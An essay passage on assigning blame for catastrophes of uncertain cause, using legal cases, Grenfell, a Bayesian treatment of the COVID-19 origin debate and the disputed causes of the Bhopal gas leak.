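# Assigning Blame for Catastrophes Whose Cause Cannot Be Established

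## What it means to assign blame without a known cause

People never agree on what caused some disasters, because the evidence that would settle it burned, sank, was withheld or never existed. Courts and governments still have to decide who answers for the harm, whether by ruling on a claim or by saying if they hold another government responsible, and they can't really decline. A judge who dismisses a claim because nobody can prove the cause is still deciding that the victim will bear the loss.

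A standard English illustration is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas after water burst through the hull into its engine room. The owners claimed on their insurance, arguing that a submarine had hit the ship, while the insurers argued that the hull was worn out. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable, but he accepted it as the best remaining explanation because he had already rejected the insurers' account of how the hull failed. The House of Lords overturned his decision in 1985. As the Court of Appeal recounted in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the Lords held that a judge need not choose between the parties' explanations and may find instead that the party with the burden of proof has not discharged it. The owners had that burden, so they lost even though no court ever established why the ship sank.

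### Three separate questions

Public argument after a disaster tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Sometimes what started the event is unknown. Suppose a grain silo explodes, and the blast destroys both a worn bearing and the corner where workers smoked. Nobody can tell whether the bearing or a cigarette ignited the dust.

Investigators may also know how a catastrophe happened but not who caused it. For example, someone might open the gates of a dam at night from a control-room account whose password six operators share.

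The last uncertainty is whether a known fault made any difference. Suppose a ferry sails with half its life jackets missing and capsizes in under a minute. The owner is clearly at fault, but nobody may have had time to put a jacket on.

Accusers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. They may take proof that the ferry owner broke the rules as proof that he caused the passengers to drown. Courts are stricter. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of a careless motorist who injures someone. In many legal systems, the victim must show that the carelessness caused the injury, not just that the motorist was driving carelessly at the time.

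### Blame, accountability and liability

Blame is the moral judgement that someone acted wrongly and that others may fairly resent or condemn them for it. People also say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, meaning only that it caused the damage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets that sense aside. Philosophers disagree about whether blaming someone is a judgement, an angry emotion, a change in how one relates to the person, or a kind of protest. The only point in this dispute that matters to an investigator is that judging a person blameworthy is not yet blaming them. A criminal can see that his partner did wrong and admire the skill of it. An inquiry can likewise judge conduct and leave the resentment to others.

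Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is an actor's duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, a body that may question them and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. The definition does not require the actor to have caused any harm.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to be punished for it. It usually requires some causal link, though the person held liable need not be part of that link. Gardner points out that an employer can be liable for what an employee caused, and an owner for what an animal or a machine caused. Lawyers say such a person "bears the risk".

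Each of the three can exist alone. Imagine that a storage tank leaks poisonous gas into a village.

- The owner maintained the tank impeccably, but a statute makes owners pay for leaks regardless, and the insurer pays without anyone asking the owner to justify anything. That is liability.
- The chief inspector, who followed a sensible schedule, must explain the schedule to a parliamentary committee that could censure her. She did nothing wrong and owes nothing, but she is accountable.
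- A walker smelled the gas an hour earlier and went home without ringing anybody. If the law of the place imposes no duty to report, he owes nothing and answers to no official body, and the villagers may still blame him.

In *Christopher Stanley Smith v Turney William Logan & Anor* (2025), the County Court at Manchester held a couple liable for an agreed £350,000 after a fire spread from their garden shed to the house next door. The judge decided that rodents had probably gnawed an indoor extension cable, which the wife's former partner had run out to the shed more than ten years before the fire. He found that the couple should have asked an electrician about the cable, but he expressed sympathy for them and said they had not been reckless or grossly negligent. The couple were partly at fault, but the £350,000 measures the damage to their neighbours' house and is a poor guide to how badly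 anyone behaved.

### Causes, triggers and conditions

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. To test for one, a court imagines the same events without the defendant's act and asks whether the victim would still have suffered the same harm. Michael Moore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that the test is appealing because it shows whether the act made a difference, which is much of what people care about when they hold someone responsible for a bad result.

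The test fails when, for example, two arsonists separately light fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so neither was necessary, and neither counts as a cause under the test. Many legal theorists instead count an event as a cause if it is a necessary member of at least one set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, dry timber and a wind form such a set, because together they would have burned down the house, but the timber and wind alone would not have. The same holds for the second fire, so both fires count as causes.

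That puzzle is different from a lack of evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. With the arsonists, everyone knows what happened, and the problem is the but-for test itself. Gardner contrasts this with a case in which two hunters fire and only one bullet hits. The but-for test works there because exactly one hunter fired the shot that hit, but the court cannot find out which one.

But-for causes are also too numerous to be much use alone, so it helps to distinguish triggering causes from enabling conditions. A triggering cause is the event or act that starts the chain. An enabling condition is an existing state of affairs that allows the event to happen or grow. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 had both. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), it began as an ordinary kitchen fire, and firefighters put out the flames in the kitchen within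 minutes of arriving. By then the fire had spread to the cladding, whose panels had a core of highly combustible polyethylene. Flames reached the top of the building within 20 minutes, and 71 people who were in the tower that night died.

The disaster would not have happened that night without the kitchen fire, and the fire would have damaged only the kitchen if not for the cladding. Both are but-for causes, but the person nearest the trigger does not necessarily deserve blame. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, wrote that the resident "bears no blame for what occurred in his flat" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2020).

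The conditions that allow a disaster can explain it better than its trigger does. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people single out as "the cause" whatever was abnormal. Every fire needs oxygen, but people cite it as the cause only when the room was supposed to be free of it. Andrew Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for this in experimental psychology. By this principle, Grenfell Tower's combustible cladding explains the disaster better than the kitchen fire does, because kitchen fires are fairly common and the cladding was the more abnormal of the two. Conditions such as cladding, maintenance and staffing also tend to leave more evidence than triggers do, which makes it easier to assign responsibility when the trigger is unknown.

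### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how probable or certain a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. American courts use three at the end of a trial. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, which Americans call a preponderance of the evidence and the English call the balance of probabilities. Some more serious matters, such as ending a parent's legal rights, need clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is higher when a mistake would do more harm. Courts in continental Europe have traditionally not varied the standard in this way. German judges, for example, must be convinced that the alleged facts are true, whether the case is civil or criminal.

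Judges define these standards in words, so *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) asked 124 American trial judges to put a percentage on each.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Ordinary civil claims | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing | Many fraud cases, ending parental rights | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

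The judges were attending training conferences, so they were not a random sample, but their figure for reasonable doubt closely matches those from surveys decades earlier. Individual judges also differ from the averages. When one federal judge polled the ten judges of his district about reasonable doubt, their answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent.

The numbers are a rough guide and do not bind any court. In the Nulty case, Lord Justice Toulson warned of "pseudo-mathematics" and denied that anyone can properly speak of a 25 percent chance that a past event happened, since it either did or did not. His argument is philosophically doubtful, because a person can be 25 percent confident about the past as easily as about the future. But the warning is sound advice to judges, because a single figure does not show how much evidence is missing, and those gaps may be the most important thing about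 the case.

Nulty concerned a fire at a recycling centre in 2005. The trial judge narrowed the possible causes to a cigarette end dropped by Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer working there, and arcing from an old cable that nobody realised was live. He thought neither was inherently likely but the cable was much less likely, and concluded that the cigarette was therefore the probable cause in law. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning. Eliminating the alternatives may persuade a judge that the remaining explanation is more likely true than not, but no rule obliges him to reach that conclusion. He must also consider the gaps in the evidence and decide whether he believes the explanation. The appeal judges did believe that the cigarette caused the fire, because Nulty had been alone in the building and a cigarette was a physically plausible cause, whereas the cable theory required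 a series of unlikely accidents.

Suppose three rival explanations for a catastrophe have probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent. The leading one falls short even of the civil standard, so nobody can prove what happened. But if the first two both involve carelessness by the same company, the probability that its carelessness caused the harm is 75 percent. The judge in the Manchester shed case reasoned similarly. He noted that one rival theory, a discarded cigarette, could not help the husband if the husband had dropped it, since that would also have been careless.

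Some inquiries, such as the one into the Grenfell Tower fire, have no burden of proof and no set threshold for their findings. The Grenfell inquiry's governing statute also barred its chairman from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. An inquiry of this kind can state what probably happened even when the evidence would not support a prosecution.

### How uncertainty becomes permanent

Permanent uncertainty is a state in which no realistic inquiry will decide between the explanations that remain. It comes about in four ways.

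- The evidence perishes, as when the Manchester fire burned off the cable insulation that might have shown tooth marks.
- Someone withholds it, as with early records on COVID-19 that China has not shared with outside investigators.
- Nobody ever recorded it. Cameras at the recycling centre filmed Nulty walking about outdoors, but the court had no footage of what he did inside.
- The evidence survives and fits several explanations equally well, as with the two hunters in the Californian case *Summers v. Tice* (1948).

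Saying that a cause will not be known is a much stronger claim than saying it is not yet known. To tell which applies, an investigator can identify the evidence that would distinguish between the remaining explanations, then ask whether anyone can still get it in time to matter. For the *Popi M*, that evidence was the shape of the hole in the hull, but the wreck lay too deep for a diver to examine it.

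The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris is a less settled case. In June 2019, two months after the fire, the South China Morning Post reported that prosecutors were considering a badly stubbed-out cigarette and an electrical fault, among other possibilities. More than five years on, they still had not identified a precise cause or charged anyone. But according to eNCA's *No culprit found five years on from Notre Dame fire* (2024), the investigating magistrates had just ordered a 3D simulation of the fire's first moments, built from images taken at the time, to compare the theories. While a test like that is pending, it is too early to say that the cause cannot be established.

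Withheld evidence is the hardest to classify because it still exists, and a new government or a court order may one day release it. One can usually say only that it will not be released before the decision is due.

It is also a mistake to stop looking for a cause too early, as nearly happened after the Grenfell Tower fire. In June 2018 the inquiry's fire investigator, Niamh Nic Daéid, reported that the cause was undetermined and, according to The Independent's *Grenfell Tower inquiry*, called for further electrical examination. By November an electrical expert had named overheated wiring in a fridge-freezer as the probable cause, as Which? reported in *Wiring in Hotpoint fridge freezer blamed for Grenfell Tower fire* (2018). The inquiry's chairman eventually said he was "in no doubt" that the fire began in that appliance, and Inside Housing records that he dismissed as "fanciful" the manufacturer's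 suggestion of a cigarette thrown from a higher window. The manufacturer, Whirlpool, had quoted the "undetermined" finding in its *Closing Submission*. It had an interest in the cause remaining undetermined, as parties with something to lose often do.

The exact fault inside the fridge-freezer was never identified. A cause can therefore be known at one level of detail and unknown at the next, and the unknown part matters only if it affects the decision. The unidentified fault hardly affected decisions about the safety of other towers, but it might affect a claim against the appliance's maker.

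Settling on a cause too early also damages physical evidence, because people stop protecting it once they think they know the answer. People also disturb evidence before they know that it matters. At the recycling centre, investigators moved the old cable before anyone had examined it closely in place or realised that it had been live.

### The order of decisions

When the cause of a catastrophe is likely to stay unknown, the decisions come in a fairly natural order. Investigators first weigh the rival explanations and see how far the evidence separates them, which is still disputed for COVID-19. They then look for failures that matter whichever explanation is true, as they could after the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Toulouse. Both steps should come before asking whether blame is fair, and which liability rule should apply, when causation cannot be proved. If records are missing, someone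 must decide whether to hold the gap against the party that controlled them. If the suspect is a state or an unidentified attacker, ordinary courts may be of little use, and governments have to choose a response themselves. Victims need compensation in the meantime, sometimes without any finding of fault, as after the disappearance of flight MH370. The remaining decisions should be made before a disaster happens. For AI systems, developers and regulators can still choose what to log, how to trace an output or an agent to its source, and which incidents to report.

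## Weighing rival explanations: the origin of COVID-19

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. Two explanations of its origin remain in serious contention. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at the city's Huanan Seafood Market, or it may have escaped through an accident at a Wuhan laboratory. Some of the evidence that could show which is correct is gone, and the Chinese government has not released much of the rest.

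### The WHO advisers' assessment

In 2021 the WHO set up a panel of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to study the origin of COVID-19. After 52 meetings, the panel published its findings in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which covers four hypotheses.

- **Spillover:** the virus passed naturally to people from wild animals, either directly or through another species.
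- **Laboratory accident:** a researcher caught the virus during fieldwork or through a lapse in laboratory safety.
- **Frozen goods:** imported frozen products carried the virus into Wuhan's markets.
- **Manipulated virus:** scientists deliberately altered a virus, which then escaped from their laboratory.

SAGO found no new evidence for the frozen-goods hypothesis, and nothing in the virus's genome that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination. It concluded that most of the published evidence supports spillover, though it could not say when, where or how the virus first infected a person. It wrote that a laboratory accident could be neither ruled out nor proved without more information. The two explanations are not equally supported, because SAGO had evidence for spillover but could hardly test the accident hypothesis.

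According to WHO (2025), China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. SAGO also wanted the health records of laboratory staff. The WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information but did not receive everything it needed. SAGO worked mostly from published papers and saw no raw data.

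Four members asked SAGO to leave their names off the list of authors. Three are from China, Russia and Cambodia, and the fourth, Carlos Morel, also resigned two weeks before publication. In February 2026 the other 23 restated their conclusions in a comment in *Nature*. Steven Novella, a neurologist who discussed the comment for Science-Based Medicine, writes that three of the four objected to the panel considering a laboratory accident at all. According to the comment, China's National Health Commission has answered the complaint about data by maintaining that it has shared everything relevant and that investigators should look at laboratories in other countries.

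### What governments have concluded

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus. In 2021 only the FBI favoured a laboratory origin, but the Department of Energy joined it in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025. FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) reports that as many as five other intelligence bodies lean towards a natural origin or are undecided. The three agencies that favour a laboratory origin don't agree on which laboratory it was.

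The American agencies also hold their views weakly. CTV News' *White House touts COVID-19 lab leak theory on new website* reports that the CIA and the Department of Energy had "low confidence" in their judgements, while the FBI had moderate confidence. In intelligence work, confidence describes the quality of the underlying information, so an agency can think a laboratory accident likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. Nobody can convert "low confidence" into a percentage. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent in 2020, but the service has not published its reasoning.

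The White House treats the question as closed. Its web page *Covid 19 Origins*, published in April 2025, attributes the pandemic to a laboratory incident involving gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus more infectious or more harmful. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, went almost as far in June 2026. Its *Press Releases 2026* described research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak.

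That statement accompanied nearly 400 pages of newly released records, including internal emails. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reported, in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, that the press release went further than the documents appeared to justify. The group has sued for such records and has long taken the laboratory hypothesis seriously, which makes its caution more credible. In the most substantial document, a May 2020 assessment, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the Wuhan institute had everything necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus, but they did not conclude that one had happened. In a March 2020 email, an intelligence analyst urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before blaming gain-of-function research.

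In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released 1,141 pages of diary entries by Anthony Fauci, who had led the American infectious-disease institute during the pandemic. According to NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026), Fauci wrote on 26 January 2020 that the market "was not the source, it was the amplifier". Paul took this to mean that Fauci had privately abandoned the market explanation. But Fauci added in the same entry that "somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans", so he doubted the market but still assumed spillover. On 1 February he noted that only two of the dozen scientists on a conference call supported a natural origin. The diaries are good evidence of what Fauci and his colleagues believed in the first weeks, but he knew too little then for them to be good evidence of where the virus came from.

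### The evidence for spillover

The strongest evidence for spillover is where the early patients were. The WHO panel describes 174 people in Wuhan whose symptoms began in December 2019. Among those with known histories, 32.8 percent had a link to the Huanan market, 22.6 percent to another market and 44.6 percent to no market. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the cases and found that patients, even those with no known connection to the Huanan market, lived unexpectedly close to it, as one would expect if the virus had spread from the market into the surrounding streets.

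Critics reply that doctors found cases near the market because they were looking there. Under the first case definition, a link to the market could help a patient qualify as a suspected case. SAGO accepts that such bias is possible. It adds that a cluster of patients cannot show that animals infected them, since an infected person could have brought the virus to a crowded market.

If the virus had arrived that way, some people must have been infected earlier. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 samples from 32,484 Wuhan blood donors, all taken before 2020, and reported finding no antibodies to the virus. This makes a large hidden outbreak unlikely but is only weak evidence against a small one. If 100 people in the city had been infected and donors were a random sample of residents, the chance that none of the 100 was a donor would still be about three in four.

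Investigators also found genetic traces of raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and palm civets in samples from the market. Early strains of the virus can infect all three. FactCheck.org quotes the virologist Joel Wertheim as saying that traces of the virus turned up where the animals had been kept. But nobody has found an infected animal. The authorities closed the market quickly, and the animals they did test were mostly from species unlikely to have carried the virus.

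Wertheim was also a senior author of a 2022 paper in *Science* that concluded, based on two early branches of the virus's family tree, that the virus jumped from animals to people at least twice. Several jumps are easier to explain with a supply of infected animals than with one laboratory accident. The White House asserts that there was only one introduction. The paper's conclusion is an inference from a limited number of early genomes, and the two branches could in principle have separated after the virus began infecting people.

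### The evidence for a laboratory accident

Much of the case for a laboratory accident starts from the outbreak's location. Jason Bannan, a former FBI scientist, notes in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* (2026) that the bats carrying related viruses live in south-west China and South-East Asia, more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology once used the city's residents as a comparison group in a study of exposure to bat viruses, because they expected little exposure there. But the institute had thousands of bat samples from south-west China and South-East Asia.

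Wertheim answers that the virus behind the 2002 SARS epidemic, which everyone accepts was a natural spillover, travelled a similar distance. Wuhan is a hub for the wildlife trade, and an outbreak in a village would probably have died out before anyone noticed. Bannan objects that animals bound for Wuhan would have passed through provinces with 318 million people, where health authorities reported no unusual respiratory disease. Wertheim's point about villages is persuasive, but those provinces also contain very large cities such as Chongqing and Chengdu.

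The case for a laboratory accident also rests on the institute's safety practices. The institute did some of its work with SARS-like viruses at biosafety level 2, the second-lowest of four levels. Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher who collaborated with the institute, told Congress he had warned that this was inadequate. Weak precautions would make an accident more likely if the institute had the virus, but nobody has shown that it did. The closest relative of SARS-CoV-2 that the institute has published, a bat virus called RaTG13, matches 96.1 percent of the genome. The two genomes have more than a thousand differences, far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct source.

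The most striking evidence concerns the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus that helps it enter human cells. No other known SARS-related coronavirus has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American partners asked a US defence research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE, which included plans to insert such sites into SARS-like viruses. Bannan writes that the site in SARS-CoV-2 is exactly where the proposal would have put one. The agency rejected the proposal. Peter Daszak, who led the American partner organisation, told Congress in 2024 that he had never asked whether the Wuhan institute went ahead with the work anyway.

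Scientists who favour spillover reply that these sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses, so SARS-CoV-2 could have acquired one without human help. Bannan himself concedes that there is no proof the institute created the virus. DEFUSE is also evidence only for a manipulated virus, not for the possibility that a researcher caught an unaltered one in a bat cave. Advocates of a laboratory origin often treat evidence for manipulation and evidence for a leaked natural virus as support for a single explanation, but the two explanations are rivals.

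### How to combine the evidence

Bayesian reasoning is a method for turning separate pieces of evidence into an overall probability. It starts with prior odds, which express how much more probable one explanation seems than another before the evidence in question comes in. An analyst then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Dividing one answer by the other gives a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by all the ratios gives the final odds:

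final odds = prior odds × ratio for evidence A × ratio for evidence B × …

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help to choose between the explanations, however suspicious it seems. American intelligence agencies in effect gave that ratio to reports that Wuhan institute staff had fallen ill in autumn 2019. The symptoms fitted several diseases, and the agencies judged that the information "neither supports nor refutes either hypothesis".

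Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, compare spillover with a laboratory accident. Ana starts with odds of 4 to 1 for spillover because other dangerous coronaviruses came from animals. Ben gives less weight to that history and starts at 1 to 1. Both then consider the cluster of cases around the market and the presence of coronavirus laboratories in the city.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, spillover to laboratory | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
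| Ratio for the market cluster | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Ratio for the city's laboratories | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Final odds | 8 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Probability of spillover | 89% | 17% |

Ana multiplies 4 × 10 × 1/5 and gets odds of 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 percent. Ben multiplies 1 × 2 × 1/10 and gets odds of 1 to 5, or about 17 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real probability.

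Ana thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for a laboratory outbreak to come to light around a market selling live wildlife. Ben thinks doctors' early focus on the market explains much of the pattern. A laboratory accident would happen in a city that has a laboratory, so the ratio depends on how often a spillover would surface in such a city. Ana puts this at one time in five and Ben at one in ten. Someone who assumed that spillovers are equally likely to infect anyone in China would put Wuhan's chance below one in a hundred, since the city has 11 million of the country's 1.4 billion people. Someone who thought spillovers nearly always surface in big cities with a wildlife trade would choose a much higher figure.

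Ana's final odds of spillover are 40 times Ben's. The market cluster accounts for a factor of 5, the prior for a factor of 4 and the laboratories for a factor of 2. If Ben adopted only Ana's ratio for the cluster, his probability of spillover would rise from 17 to 50 percent. Adopting only her prior would raise it to 44 percent, and adopting only her ratio for the laboratories would raise it to 29 percent. They should therefore spend their time on how doctors found the early cases and argue less about the laboratories.

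Priors can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. The Livermore analysts placed "equal weight" on a natural origin, a leaked natural virus and a leaked modified virus. If they meant equal probabilities, they put the chance of a laboratory origin at two in three. If they had merged the two kinds of leak before assigning equal weights, it would have been one in two, with no change in the evidence.

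### Published estimates

Most scientists who have given an opinion favour spillover. In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey of 168 experts. On average, they gave a natural origin a probability of 77 percent, or odds of a little over 3 to 1. About one in five thought another origin was at least as likely. The average is closer to Ana's answer than to Ben's, but it doesn't show which evidence the experts disagreed about.

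A public debate that ended in early 2024 did reveal the inputs. Rootclaim, a company that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed events, had calculated that a laboratory leak was the most likely origin. Its founder, Saar Wilf, bet $100,000 that he could defend that view against Peter Miller, who argued for spillover. Both judges ruled for Miller.

The market cluster was one of the main points of dispute. Rootclaim gave it a modest ratio, arguing that an outbreak was likely to be noticed at a busy market wherever the virus came from. Miller gave it an enormous ratio, replying that Wuhan has many busy places but few that sell wild animals. Ana and Ben disagree over the same input, though by much less. The judges reached their verdict after a long argument in which each side could attack the other's numbers. That is more scrutiny than most published probabilities get, though the verdict is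 not scientific proof.

### What concealment proves

China's secrecy may be only weak evidence of a laboratory accident, though many people treat it as a confession. Its weight depends on how likely the government would be to withhold data under each explanation. Suppose that probability is 0.9 after a laboratory accident and 0.7 after a market spillover. Secrecy would then be about 1.3 times as likely after an accident, and taking it into account would lower Ana's probability of spillover from 89 to 86 percent and Ben's from 17 to 13 percent.

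The 0.7 is a guess, but there are good reasons to set it high. A spillover at the market would embarrass the officials responsible for regulating the wildlife trade. The government has promoted the idea that the virus came from abroad, which either explanation would contradict. It has also withheld evidence relevant to both explanations, including information about market animals as well as laboratories.

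Selective secrecy would be more informative. If a government would publish everything about its markets and nothing about its laboratories with probability 0.3 after an accident and 0.05 after a spillover, the likelihood ratio would be 6 to 1 in favor of an accident. WHO describes no such pattern, since China has withheld the requested material on both markets and laboratories.

The same test applies to other governments. Congress has twice ordered American agencies to declassify intelligence on the pandemic's origin. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that officials still blacked out substantial parts of the records they released in 2026. The redactions may hide something important about the virus, but agencies also redact documents to protect sources or avoid embarrassment. A court may have separate legal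 reasons to count missing records against the party that held them, regardless of what their absence shows about the facts.

### How the comparison goes wrong

Early public certainty about the virus's origin did lasting damage. On a conference call on 1 February 2020, scientists discussed a possible laboratory origin. Several participants then wrote an influential paper, "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", which argued against a laboratory origin. Fauci made uncredited editorial suggestions, according to *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of how American health officials communicated during the pandemic. *Breaking Trust* faults him for consistently promoting one explanation without acknowledging its rivals. The virologist Felicia Goodrum gave NPR a kinder interpretation, that Fauci may have been less certain with colleagues than with a frightened public.

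Either way, when the private doubts became public, many people took them as evidence of a cover-up. Changing one's mind as data arrives is respectable, but it looks much worse in someone who never admitted any doubt. The White House has since claimed the opposite with equal certainty. Its press secretary called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth" in January 2025, when the CIA had only low confidence in it.

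Double counting is harder to spot. Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something beyond the others. Wuhan's distance from the bats and its coronavirus laboratories both bear on why the outbreak began there. An analyst who gives each a ratio of 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get 1 to 25 has probably counted much of the same coincidence twice. The market evidence has a similar problem. Patients near the market and virus traces inside it both reflect how intensively investigators searched there, so one bias could inflate both.

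Expert opinions can also rest on overlapping evidence. If three intelligence agencies each independently found evidence that favoured a laboratory origin by 2 to 1, their combined ratio would be 8 to 1. If all three relied on the same reports, it would stay at 2 to 1. Livermore is a Department of Energy laboratory, so its assessment and the department's should not count as two independent assessments. Scientists who sign letters should not simply be added up either. In 2023, 156 scientists wrote in the *Journal of Virology* that spillover had the strongest support, and another 120 later wrote to agree, but they had largely read the same papers.

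People also misjudge missing evidence. The White House argues that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. How much its absence matters depends on how hard anyone looked. If a search had a 90 percent chance of finding the infected animals after a spillover, finding none would be one-tenth as likely with a spillover as without one. If the search had only a 20 percent chance, finding none would be four-fifths as likely, which is only weak evidence against a spillover. The 20 percent figure seems closer for Wuhan, because investigators tested few animals of the right species before the market emptied.

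Finally, many Americans judge the question by party loyalty, which has no bearing on what happened in Wuhan. A laboratory leak became a Republican position and spillover a Democratic one. One remedy is to write down each likelihood ratio, with reasons, before multiplying them. Another is to imagine the same fact favouring the other explanation. For example, someone who dismisses the market cluster because investigators looked mainly at the market should ask whether they would be as sceptical of a cluster found the same way around the Wuhan institute.

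### What can be decided without an answer

Governments don't need to know the origin of COVID-19 to reduce the risk of another pandemic. Ana thinks there is an 11 percent chance that a laboratory accident led to some 20 million deaths, and Ben thinks there is a 17 percent chance that a spillover did, so both should want safer laboratories and safer markets. Knowing the origin for certain would do little to weaken the case for either, because animal viruses have caused other epidemics and laboratories have had other accidents.

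Practical steps for markets include testing wildlife farms and traders, and tracing where animals come from before they reach a city. SAGO has recommended such studies for several years. Steps for laboratories include independent inspections and stricter containment for work on viruses that might infect people. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new rules for risky research to replace those of earlier administrations, but Bannan reports that the White House science office had not finished them by August 2026.

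Blaming the Wuhan institute's researchers or the market's traders for starting the outbreak, by contrast, requires knowing which explanation is true, as would suing China on that ground. But some conduct was wrong either way. Bannan, who favours a laboratory origin, criticises the Wuhan police for stopping doctors from sharing information early in the outbreak. This hampered efforts to trace how patients had caught the virus, and it would have been just as harmful if the virus had come from a raccoon dog.

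## Finding failures that matter under every explanation: Bhopal and Toulouse

The Wuhan police acted wrongly whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. Investigators can look for failures like that in four steps.

1. List the explanations that the surviving evidence does not rule out.
2. List the known failures, such as a broken alarm or an ignored warning.
3. Take each failure with each explanation in turn. Assume that the explanation is true, and ask whether fewer people would have come to harm if someone had put the failure right.
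4. Assign responsibility first for the failures that contributed under every explanation.

Step 3 repeats the but-for test for each explanation. The method is useful because some failures can be assessed without agreeing on how likely the explanations are. Suppose a fire had two possible causes, and a locked exit had a 90 percent chance of causing deaths under either one. The chance that the locked exit caused deaths is then 90 percent, however likely each cause is. But if a frayed cable mattered under only one explanation, and that explanation has a probability of 40 percent, the chance that the cable contributed is at most 40 percent.

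### How water reached the tank at Bhopal

Early on 3 December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical. According to the archived encyclopedia entry *Bhopal disaster*, the state government confirmed 3,787 deaths from the gas, while others estimate 16,000 or more. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of Union Carbide India Limited, which ran the factory.

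Almost everyone agrees that the gas escaped because water got into storage tank E610. BARPI (2014), the French environment ministry's bureau for industrial accidents, puts the amounts at 500 litres of water and 42 tonnes of MIC. The two react and give off heat, which speeds up the reaction until the pressure forces gas out of the tank. How the water got in is disputed, and the chemical engineer Fiona Macleod describes four accounts in *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014).

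India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research blamed pipe washing. Workers were flushing a filter more than 100 metres from the tank, and they had not inserted a spade, a metal plate that blocks a pipe. On this account, the water backed up and ran into the tank through shared vent pipes. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* says the water likely passed a valve that did not seal properly and went through a "jumper" pipe joining two vent lines. Critics object that the water had too little pressure to climb seven metres and travel 150, and that closed valves were in the way. Investigators also found no water when they drilled into the lowest point of the vent pipe two months later. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened, and that the hot gas could have cleared the pipe.

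Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy it hired, argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose directly to the tank. *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988) is the standard statement of this case. The evidence is all circumstantial and includes a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. The workers on shift that night reject the story. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian investigation, said that the safety manuals found at the plant did not mention the danger of water reacting with stored MIC, and asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers (*Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, Los Angeles Times, December 1985). His objection is weaker if the worker only wanted to spoil a batch of MIC, which takes less knowledge than planning a disaster.

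Neither side officially adopted either of the other two accounts. One is slow contamination. The tank sat unused for about six weeks, and water or caustic solution could have seeped in if the tank was not under nitrogen pressure. The evidence against this account is that chemists reproduced the tank's residue by adding a single dose of water to MIC and chloroform. This shows that one dose was enough, but other routes might leave the same residue. Varadarajan also maintained that a little water and a trace of iron could start the reaction, while Union Carbide insisted that it took at least 120 gallons of water (about 450 litres).

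The remaining possibility is that a worker connected the wrong hose. There is some evidence that workers had repeatedly failed to move MIC out of E610 because the tank would not hold pressure. One of them might have tried to connect a nitrogen hose and connected water by mistake. The usual objection is that the two lines had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes. Macleod isn't convinced, noting that an estimated 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars.

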